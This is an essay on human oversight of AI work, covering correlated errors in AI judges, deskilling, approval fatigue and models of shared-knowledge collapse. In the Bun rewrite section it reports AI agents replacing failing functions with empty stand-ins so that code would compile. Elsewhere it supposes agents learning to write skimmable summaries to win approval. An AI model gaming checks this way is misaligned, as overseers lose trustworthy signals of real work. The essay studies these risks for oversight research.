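Better models may not solve the problem of checking AI's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer substantially more often if they were more accurate overall, or if they shared a developer or a base architecture. Part of the reason may be that some wrong answers are nearly right, so better models are more likely to choose them. Even so, if the pattern holds, future models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones will be harder for other models to catch.

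Using a different kind of AI checker does not necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested how well large language models (LLMs) and "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge, mark work against written criteria. The LLMs repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at a high effort setting. Similar training or an overly literal reading of the criteria could explain this. Human markers also disagreed about some of the work, so a few of the "errors" may have been defensible.

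Hossain and colleagues recommend testing AI judges on a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes the judges share. People would then spend their time checking the judges, which takes far fewer hours than checking all of the AI's work. They would still need to know the right answers to those examples, and nobody yet knows the right answers to questions such as whether a ten-year plan is wise.

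### Does AI help people to check?

A firm could also keep people in charge of checking and give them AI assistance. If people and models make different mistakes, they should do better together than either does alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this in ten fact-checking experiments, with an average of 185 hours of human rating in each. People worked without help in one experiment, and in eight they saw different parts of an AI assistant's output, such as its search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict. In the last, they saw AI arguments for and against a statement's accuracy. People relied too much on the assistant when they saw its verdict and confidence, but were better at judging when to trust it when they saw only search results and evidence.

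*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets in six fields. People and models together could potentially do considerably better than either alone. But with the forms of assistance the study tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. Combining human and AI judgements afterwards improved little, on average, on the better of the two.

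AI assistance can make people more accurate overall but worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. People working alone answer 70 of those 90 correctly, and 5 of the 10 that the AI gets wrong, for a total of 75. With the AI's help, they answer 86 of the 90 correctly but only 2 of the other 10, for a total of 88. A manager who looks at the total will think the assistance is a success. But the people responsible for catching the AI's mistakes now catch 2 instead of 5, because they have started to make the same mistakes it does.

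Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, may be part of the reason. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who judged the output of an AI system they knew was usually but not always correct. It concludes that it is difficult to give such people useful help. Both this work and the study by Shi and colleagues leave open whether better assistance could succeed. They also measure only how well people check today, not how years of relying on AI would affect their skill.

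### Proofs that a computer can check

Checking has kept up with AI best in mathematics. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every logical step of a proof, once someone has written the proof out in full detail. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how its Claude model wrote out a proof of one of the most famous theorems in mathematics this way, which mathematicians had expected to take years. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. A person reading 500 lines an hour full time would need about 13 years to read them.

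Because Lean checked the AI's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians need to confirm only that the statement it checked really is the theorem. A second program compared that statement with the version in Lean's main library, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same work said the result revealed nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what this kind of checking can now do.

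AI agents can also put older human work into a form that Lean can check. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that agents from the company Axiom Math turned the Stacks Project into some 16 million lines of Lean. The project is a reference work of about 7,654 pages that mathematicians have been building since 2005. Many of its results depend on earlier ones, so an unnoticed error in one could undermine others.

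Lean can keep up because it doesn't need an expert's time for each proof. It isn't a language model, so it doesn't share the blind spots of the agents whose work it checks. Lean can have faults too. Mereja reports that in the summer of 2026 a bug in Lean's core briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known unsolved problem. But a fault in one small program is much easier to find and repair than faults scattered through millions of lines.

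The same method works outside mathematics wherever someone can state the requirement exactly. Mehta notes that engineers use it on chip designs. French researchers have used it to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. Such a check can show that the software follows a formal version of the rules, but not that the rules are fair or that whoever translated the law into formal terms understood it.

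### Rewriting large programs with AI agents

Most software has no formal proof that it is correct, but good tests can provide some of the same assurance. Bun is a program that developers use to run JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, supervised up to about 64 copies of Claude at once. The change added just over a million lines, which would take one person about a year to read at 500 lines an hour.

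Sumner read a lot of the code but relied mainly on tests and AI reviewers. For each change, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers could see the change but not the writer's reasoning, and they had instructions to assume the change was wrong. They caught real faults, including one that would have made the program release the same piece of memory twice.

Bun's tests made over a million separate checks. They were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on both the old version and the new one. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, considers this a crucial reason the project was possible. Sumner merged the new version only after it passed every test on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the agents had not skipped any.

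Human supervision still mattered. When Sumner asked the agents to make the code compile (convert into a form a computer can run), they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. This met the target but defeated its purpose. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, and Bun's developers have fixed them all. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages, and two AI reviewers and a million checks failed to catch it. Rust keeps that kind of line in the version developers use for testing but drops it from the finished product, so the fault didn't show up in testing.

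Sumner says the new version also fixes 128 older bugs. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, but there is outside evidence that the new version works in practice. Willison found signs of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

GitHub went more slowly when it used its Copilot coding agent to rewrite the program that runs Copilot in Rust. Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that the result was 800,000 lines and that such a rewrite was unaffordable before AI agents.

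InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the rewrite took about 14.5 weeks and combined automated tests with human review. GitHub kept releasing new versions while it replaced the old code in 128 sets of changes, about nine a week, averaging more than 6,000 lines each. Nobody could study that much code closely, but working in stages gave the team many chances to notice a problem before building more on top of it.

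Bun and GitHub both had an older program that defined what the new one should do. A firm that asks agents for a new product has to decide for itself what the tests should require. Agents can also write the tests, but if they misunderstand what the firm wants, they may build the same mistake into both the product and its tests, and the product will pass.

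## Do people who rely on AI lose the skill to catch its errors?

Jarred Sumner had created Bun and knew what its code was for, which helped when his agents replaced faulty functions with empty ones. Someone who had only ever supervised agents might have seen that the program compiled and moved on. If delegation leaves fewer people with Sumner's kind of knowledge, errors will become harder to notice even when somebody is looking for them.

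Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough, so people miss errors they could have found. Deskilling means that people lack a skill because a machine does the work. Experienced people may lose the skill, and beginners may never learn it. The difference affects how quickly people could recover.

| | Could the person find the error? | What happens if the AI is switched off? | What would help? |
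|---|---|---|---|
| **Automation bias** | Yes, with more effort | Performance recovers almost at once | Better incentives and fewer requests to review |
| **Fading skill** | Not any more | Performance stays low until practice restores it | Regular work without AI |
| **Skill never acquired** | No, and never could | There is no skill to restore | Training from the start, which can take years |

### Bainbridge's ironies

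In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described these problems in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator mostly watches, but has to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Physical skills get worse without use, so an expert who has only been watching may have become a novice. A skilled operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an unpractised one overshoots in both directions and then can't tell whether the odd readings come from the fault or from the corrections.

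Operators also lose their understanding of a plant when they stop controlling it, because people remember best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must suddenly take over has no time for that. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

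Watching for rare faults is also hard. Even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can judge only whether those decisions seem acceptable. About thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

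Much of the work people now give to AI leaves more time to catch mistakes than running a chemical plant does. A lawyer who doubts an AI's memo can usually spend a day rereading the cases, whereas a plant operator may have seconds. But alarms warn the operator of many known faults, and the lawyer gets no such warning when a well-written memo misstates the law.

### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested automation bias in three experiments with 1,372 people. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting but wrong answers, and gave people an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. People accepted its wrong answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. Using the assistant also made them more confident, even when it led them into an error. In one experiment,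 people received payment and feedback for each question, but a faulty assistant still made them less accurate. People who trusted AI more, or who enjoyed hard thinking less, accepted its wrong answers more often.

An 80% acceptance rate may be less bad than it sounds, because a busy person does well to accept most answers from an assistant that is nearly always right, even though some errors will get through. People's behavior in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) is harder to defend. The advice in its five experiments was usually wrong, yet people with access to it almost stopped answering "I don't know". When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers that they knew or could have worked out.

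Paying people for accuracy brought back some of the "I don't know" answers, which suggests that the AI had made people less willing to use their judgement but hadn't damaged it. That is encouraging for course correction, since better incentives can work quickly. But people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to seek a second opinion, so automation bias can keep them from noticing that something is wrong, which is the first step in correcting it.

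Wrong AI advice can also mislead professionals. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study in which correct AI advice made 223 healthcare professionals far more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review adds that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Having the AI explain its reasoning does not reliably help, and sometimes increases trust in a wrong recommendation.

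### How approval becomes routine

AI agents often stop to ask their user for permission before they act. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these requests reduce the attention they depend on, because users get so many that they stop looking closely at what they are approving. Researchers call this approval fatigue.

A programmer's agent might ask for permission 200 times a day, with one request in 1,000 being harmful. Reading each request carefully would take two minutes, or nearly seven hours a day in total. Clicking "approve" without reading would take five seconds, or about 17 minutes a day. A programmer who did that would approve something harmful about once a week, and might not find out. On the other days, careful reading would have seemed like a waste of time. If the agent became ten times safer, a harmful request would arrive only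 about once in ten working weeks, and the programmer would have even less reason to read the requests.

People also start to rely on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers who mostly approve code become less familiar with it and find even simple faults hard to fix.

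If a developer trains an agent to win approval, and tired users routinely approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Approval would become a proxy for good work, like the reported crime figures in Christiano's account. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this feedback loop is possible but have not measured it.

They sum up their case as "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of their evidence comes from self-reports, early studies and older research on automation, so it's stronger on attention than on lasting loss of skill. They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and the user has to follow a plan with many steps as it unfolds. That explains why adapting would be harder, but users could also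 adapt by letting agents do less without permission or by asking to see fewer, more important decisions, both of which Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

### Do experienced people lose skill?

The best-known evidence comes from doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 examinations, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

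*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Share of examinations that found a growth | Poland, experienced doctors | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, less experienced doctors |
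|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after using it | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more while they had the AI. Once it was gone, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group's performance differed significantly from where it had started.

One possible explanation is that any loss is temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. If so, their result reflects reduced effort more than fading skill. It would be surprising if doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience forgot within three months how to recognise a growth, especially as they still did almost half of their examinations without AI.

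The Polish decline may also have had a cause other than AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled after the system arrived, from 795 to 1,382 (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the clinics take more patients from the waiting list. The doctors' total workload may therefore have grown less than the number of examinations, but the mix of patients could have changed. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Yet even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived, as one would expect if the patients or the working conditions had changed.

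The Norwegian study can't rule out a loss either. Its margin of error for experienced doctors allows for a fall from about 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. One study is too little to show that experienced doctors lose skill, and neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study followed anyone through many years of relying on AI.

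### Do beginners still learn?

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at a large Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Students who practised with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those who practised alone, but scored 17% worse on a later test without it (KQED, *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*).

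Another group used a version that gave hints but withheld the answers. These students solved 127% more practice problems and did as well on the test as students without AI. The hints prevented the harm but did not improve learning. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned. That makes the problem harder to correct, because students who think they understand a topic are unlikely to ask for more practice.

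Even fifteen minutes with an AI can affect how well people solve problems without it afterwards. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults a series of fraction problems and provided some participants with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and the AI had helped weak participants meet that threshold, which may account for part of the gap.

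A second experiment measured everyone's ability beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. They chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of that gap. Liu and colleagues also found signs that people gave up more readily after using AI, though the overall difference was clear only in the first experiment. People probably missed some practice or got used to quick answers, since fifteen minutes can't erase the ability to subtract fractions. Their pay also did not depend on getting the problems right.

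*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied a skill more directly relevant to supervising AI. In the study, 52 programmers completed two tasks with a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, but they did not finish significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

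How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| What programmers asked the AI to do | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Answer a few questions, then take over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Find or fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Explain concepts only | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Write code and explain it | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
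| Write code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The programmers who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who handed everything over to it, and scored 26 points higher on the quiz. The groups were tiny and the programmers chose their own methods, so more curious programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which need less input from the programmer than the chat assistant in their study.

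Beginners don't always lose skill by using AI. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), people learning to program with an AI code generator made more progress and fewer errors than those without it. When they later worked without the generator, they did about as well as the other group. A week later they did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Between the AI-assisted tasks they had to change code by hand, which may have given them the practice that Liu's participants missed.

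Longer-term evidence is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records suggested that AI was replacing practice tended to gain skill more slowly. The pattern did not appear among users who had reached major contests that ban AI. This may be because those contests admit people who use AI to support their practice and screen out people who use it as a substitute.

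Nobody yet knows whether beginners across the economy are learning less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure learning but include few people, while data on AI use at work cover many people but mainly record what they produce, not what they could do without AI.

### Where will future experts come from?

Today's beginners will have to catch AI's errors in ten or twenty years. Junior lawyers, programmers and analysts learn partly by doing simple work that seniors correct, and much of that work is now easy to automate. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves their wages immediately, but the resulting shortage of experts comes later and affects the whole profession.

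A hypothetical profession has 1,000 experts. Each trains for ten years and then works for 25, so 40 retire every year and 40 newly trained people replace them. Firms then halve the number of trainees.

| Years after the cut | Experts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 900 |
| 25 | 700 |
| 35 | 500 |

For ten years, no problem is visible. If firms notice the shortage in year 15 and immediately take on as many trainees as before, the number of experts still falls to 700, because the new trainees don't qualify until year 25. The delay would be shorter if AI tutors could speed up training, and the shortage would matter less if each expert could supervise more work.

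Weak evidence suggests that entry-level work is shrinking. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous review paper, cites official American figures showing that employment of computer programmers has fallen by 27.5% since 2023. It also says that technology jobs for British graduates fell by 46% in 2024, and treats both figures as signs that AI is eliminating entry-level jobs.

Other causes are plausible. American statistics count "computer programmers" separately from the larger group of software developers, so a change in job titles could explain part of the fall. Technology firms also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when borrowing became more expensive. A better test would compare junior and senior hiring within the same firms, for jobs that AI can and can't do. Even that comparison could mislead, because firms often cut junior hiring first in any downturn. The cause matters because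 hiring usually recovers after a downturn, whereas automated jobs may not come back.

Juniors who do get hired may also learn less if they give the difficult parts of their work to AI. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) argues that generative AI is disrupting Google Summer of Code, where newcomers contribute to open-source software under a mentor, and that this makes mentors more important.

### When does losing a skill mean losing control?

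Most people who use calculators have become worse at long division, and it has done them little harm. Losing a skill that machines perform reliably can free time for something better. To correct a machine's mistakes, people mainly need to recognize when it is wrong, and sometimes they can do that without knowing how to do the work themselves. Postmasters could see that Horizon's figures were wrong by counting their cash, and mathematicians can trust a proof that Lean has checked even if they couldn't have written it.

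Where no such check exists, the skill of doing the work is harder to separate from the skill of finding errors in it. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers who had done more of the work themselves were better at spotting faults in code. The operators Bainbridge described needed to have controlled a plant to understand what it was doing. An experienced editor may be able to spot a weak argument without writing a better one, but most editors have spent years writing.

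Even if a reviewer loses all skill at catching errors, people can end up safer if the AI has improved enough. The agent in the earlier example makes 200 requests a day. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a careful programmer catches 80% of those, one gets through about every 25 working days. If the agent becomes ten times safer and the programmer stops catching anything, one gets through about every 50 working days. But if a faulty update then makes the agent as bad as it was at first, one gets through about every five working days. The programmer no longer has the skill to limit the damage and may be slow to notice that the agent has changed.

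Only some people need to keep these skills, but there must be enough of them who don't depend on the same AI, and they need access to the evidence and the authority to act on it. A small group could be enough for a field such as aircraft safety, but not for reviewing the everyday decisions of millions of firms, where an error may look significant only to someone who knows the local business.

### Practice without AI

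Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Simulators can prepare people for rare events that trainers know about, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has imagined. She therefore wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of set responses to particular faults.

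*Cognitive Debt* says that pilots who rely on automation can lose awareness of their situation as well as manual skill, and cites Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. We can't tell from one accident how much extra practice would have helped, but this one closely fits Bainbridge's description of a person who suddenly has to take over in unusual conditions.

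Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly work without AI, rotate between assisted and unassisted tasks, and record their own view before seeing the agent's when they review its work. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Managers might avoid that by telling reviewers in advance that some errors will be planted, then identifying each one afterwards.

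There is less evidence about how well such measures work. The Norwegian doctors kept their detection rate when they returned to unaided work, which suggests that a period of AI use need not do lasting harm. If AI did cause the decline in the Polish study, alternating between aided and unaided work may not be enough. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback about people's own thinking led them to delegate less of it to an AI assistant, but using an assistant less may not preserve a skill for years.

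Banning AI during practice is also hard to enforce. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it. After a stricter warning, 25% still did. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings.

Cost is another obstacle, as it is for human review, because rivals may choose not to spend the money. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little practice on the job. Managers will find that spending hardest to justify when the system has worked for years without a serious failure.

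## Can a society's shared knowledge decline while its decisions improve?

A programmer who spends a day tracing a rare fault gets a working program. If she also posts the explanation online, strangers may use it for years, but she gains almost nothing from posting it. When an AI agent fixes the fault for her, her program works sooner, but nobody writes the explanation. She may lose some skill, as the experiments on beginners suggest, and others lose an answer they might have needed.

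In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model the loss of shared knowledge mathematically. In their model, AI advice improves decisions at first but can eventually leave them worse than they were before AI.

### Knowledge as a by-product

The model separates general knowledge, which a community shares, from knowledge of one particular situation. A doctor needs to know how a disease works and what is wrong with her patient. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that knowledge of a particular situation is worthless without general knowledge.

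When a doctor works through a difficult case, she learns about her patient and also adds to medicine's shared knowledge. She makes the effort for her patient's sake, and nobody pays her for that contribution. If an AI system gives her the diagnosis, she has much less reason to make the effort, so she contributes less to what other doctors can learn.

In the model, everyone estimates two numbers, one about the world and one about their own situation. A decision fully succeeds if both estimates fall within one unit of the truth. Precision, the measure of accuracy, is 1 divided by the variance of the error. An estimate with precision p is close enough with probability

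G(p) = 2Φ(√p) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A precision of 1 gives a 68% chance, and a precision of 4 gives 95%.

X is the precision of shared knowledge. Y is the precision of what a person knows about their own situation:

Y = 1/σ² + λ_I × e + τ_A

The first term is what people know without trying. The second is what they learn through effort e, and τ_A is the precision of the AI's advice. If all the value comes from combining the two kinds of knowledge, a decision succeeds with probability G(X) × G(Y). Effort costs e^α / α, so people increase it until a little more would cost as much as it gains them:

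λ_I × G(X) × g(Y) = e^(α−1)

Here g is the slope of G, and G flattens as precision rises. Effort therefore becomes more rewarding as shared knowledge grows and less rewarding as AI advice improves.

The next generation inherits shared knowledge with precision

X' = 1 / (Σ² + 1 / (X + λ_G × I × e))

I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ_G is how much each unit of effort, e, adds to the pool. Σ² is how fast the world changes, making old knowledge outdated. Each person's contribution to the pool is too small to affect their own decisions, so they ignore it when they choose e.

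Whether shared knowledge can vanish depends on α. When the stock of shared knowledge, X, is small, keeping it steady takes effort proportional to X², but people choose effort proportional to X^(1/(2(α−1))). If α − 1 is below 1/4, that exponent is greater than 2, so as X falls, people's effort falls faster than the effort needed, and a small stock shrinks towards zero. Acemoglu and colleagues call this end state knowledge collapse. With moderately accurate AI, a community that starts with enough shared knowledge can still keep it, but above a critical accuracy, every community ends in collapse.

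### A worked example

Suppose α is 1.2, Σ² is 0.1, σ² and both λs are 1, and 10,000 people pool their knowledge. Without AI, X settles near 5.7 and about 67% of decisions succeed. Then an AI system becomes available whose advice has a precision of 1.

| Periods after AI arrives | Shared knowledge (X) | Decisions that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5.71 | 67.1% |
| 0 | 5.71 | 82.8% |
| 1 | 3.68 | 79.6% |
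| 2 | 2.74 | 76.0% |
| 3 | 2.19 | 72.6% |
| 4 | 1.84 | 69.5% |
| 5 | 1.58 | 66.7% |

For four periods after the AI arrives, people are better off than before, even though shared knowledge is falling throughout. Their success rate then drops to about 57% after ten periods and 45% after twenty, and continues towards zero. Yet nobody gains by ignoring the AI's advice. In period 5, someone who did so would succeed only 54% of the time.

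A less accurate AI would have served these people better in the long run.

| Precision of AI advice | Long-run X | Long-run success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 | 67.1% |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 68.6% |
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 69.2% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 68.5% |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 65.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 58.9% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0% |

Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under a mild condition on what people know without effort, long-run welfare rises with AI accuracy up to some point and then falls. That point can be zero, in which case any increase in accuracy lowers long-run welfare.

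### How strongly does effort respond?

The collapse in the example depends on people's effort being very sensitive to the reward for it. The AI's advice reduces the reward for extra effort by 57%, and people respond by cutting their effort by almost 99%. With α at 1.2, a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 5%.

If α is 2 instead, a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 1%. Suppose 38.5 people share their knowledge, so that X again starts near 5.7. The same AI then raises the success rate from 71% to 84%. As shared knowledge declines a little, with X falling to about 4.5, the success rate settles at 82%, still much higher than before the AI. Extremely accurate AI would still erode shared knowledge in this version, but a small stock would not collapse to zero just because it is small.

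Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Acemoglu and colleagues do not fit their theoretical model to data. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, think the most important thing to measure is how effort responds. They expect the response to vary a lot, because licensing, liability and reputation give doctors, lawyers and engineers reasons to keep learning that are largely unrelated to the next case they handle.

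The model also underestimates how long a society could take to recover lost knowledge. Its people live for one period and choose their effort afresh, so they never lose the ability to learn. If the AI in the example disappeared after period 5, X would climb back above 5 within three periods. A profession that had stopped training juniors could not recover nearly as fast.

### When AI makes discoveries

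In the basic model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This assumption was already doubtful when the paper appeared, and AI systems have since solved research problems in mathematics. Kallel and El Louadi consider it the assumption most open to challenge from evidence, and cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist.

Acemoglu and colleagues deal with this in an extension. They add a constant, τ_syn, for knowledge that AI produces without people:

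X' = 1 / (Σ² + 1 / (X + λ_G × I × e + τ_syn))

Shared knowledge can no longer fall to zero. They say that more accurate advice still lowers it, so their main conclusions hold as long as AI cannot fully replace human learning. The direction of the effect does stay the same, but its size changes a great deal. If AI discoveries add 1 each period in the example, about an eighth of what people used to contribute, X settles near 2.8 and the success rate at 76%, well above the 67% before AI.

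A society's shared knowledge can stay permanently at half its old level while its decisions remain better than they used to be. But if the AI failed, people on their own would at first succeed 62% of the time instead of 67%. A discovery counts here only if people can understand and use it, which is easier for a protein structure than for a proof millions of lines long.

Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the people in the model are all alike. In real communities, some older experts spend their time teaching, setting standards and correcting mistakes, much as grandmothers help to raise children. AI advice on their own problems gives them no reason to stop, because they don't do this work to solve those problems. Mathematically, their work would add a constant, as AI discoveries do, so knowledge could no longer get stuck at zero.

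This is a strong objection, and the example suggests that such experts would not need to contribute much. But if firms stopped hiring beginners, the number of experts would eventually fall, and a model without ageing cannot show that decline.

### Skill traps and calm periods

Two other models from 2026 reach similar warnings by different routes. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, focus on skill, which the model of knowledge collapse leaves out. H is human skill, D is the share of work people delegate, and both run from 0 to 1:

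dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

People gain skill from the work they still do and forget at rate β as they delegate. Learning also requires some existing skill, so once skill, H, is near zero, it recovers extremely slowly, at a pace set by the small number ε. In a second equation, delegation grows when AI is more capable than people and when others are delegating too.

In simulations, people's average skill collapses once AI reaches roughly 85% of expert ability. Average skill is above 0.8 when AI is below 80% of expert level, but only 0.16 when AI reaches 90%. Making people do a fifth of their work without AI raises that figure to 0.31. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more skill, but people would still have lost most of their skill.

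Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate in each of four fields from a single result, such as the Turkish school trial or the Polish colonoscopy study, so those results could not test the model. They also fitted the model to the mathematics scores of 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation. The fit was close, but much else changed in those schools as internet access spread. They acknowledge that the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. By their measure, which is based on test scores, GPT-4 had about reached the threshold in 2023 and later models were well past it. Nobody has yet observed the collapse they predict, though it could take years to appear.

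Shuchen Meng's *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a different work from the anonymous review of that name, borrows from the economist Hyman Minsky's account of how calm markets encourage risky borrowing. The "debt" is work that people produced with AI and could not reproduce or check themselves. They judge the risk of an AI failure from how often failures have happened:

new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × (1 if there was a crisis, otherwise 0)

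If λ is 0.1 and people initially estimate the risk at 30%, ten calm periods lower their estimate to about 10%. As their worry fades, they delegate more, which makes a crisis more likely. After a failure, pressure to maintain output can lead them to patch the problem with even more AI.

The mechanism depends on people mistaking a quiet period for a sign that the risk has fallen. Meng notes that someone who understood how growing reliance raises the risk would not necessarily feel safer after a quiet year. The simulations use illustrative numbers, and Meng leaves open for future research whether falling worry drives delegation this strongly. The idea is still useful for course correction because it explains why a long record of good results may be poor evidence that people could cope with a bad one.

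### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site where programmers have long shared solutions, fell after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) lists published estimates of the fall, including 14% and 25%.

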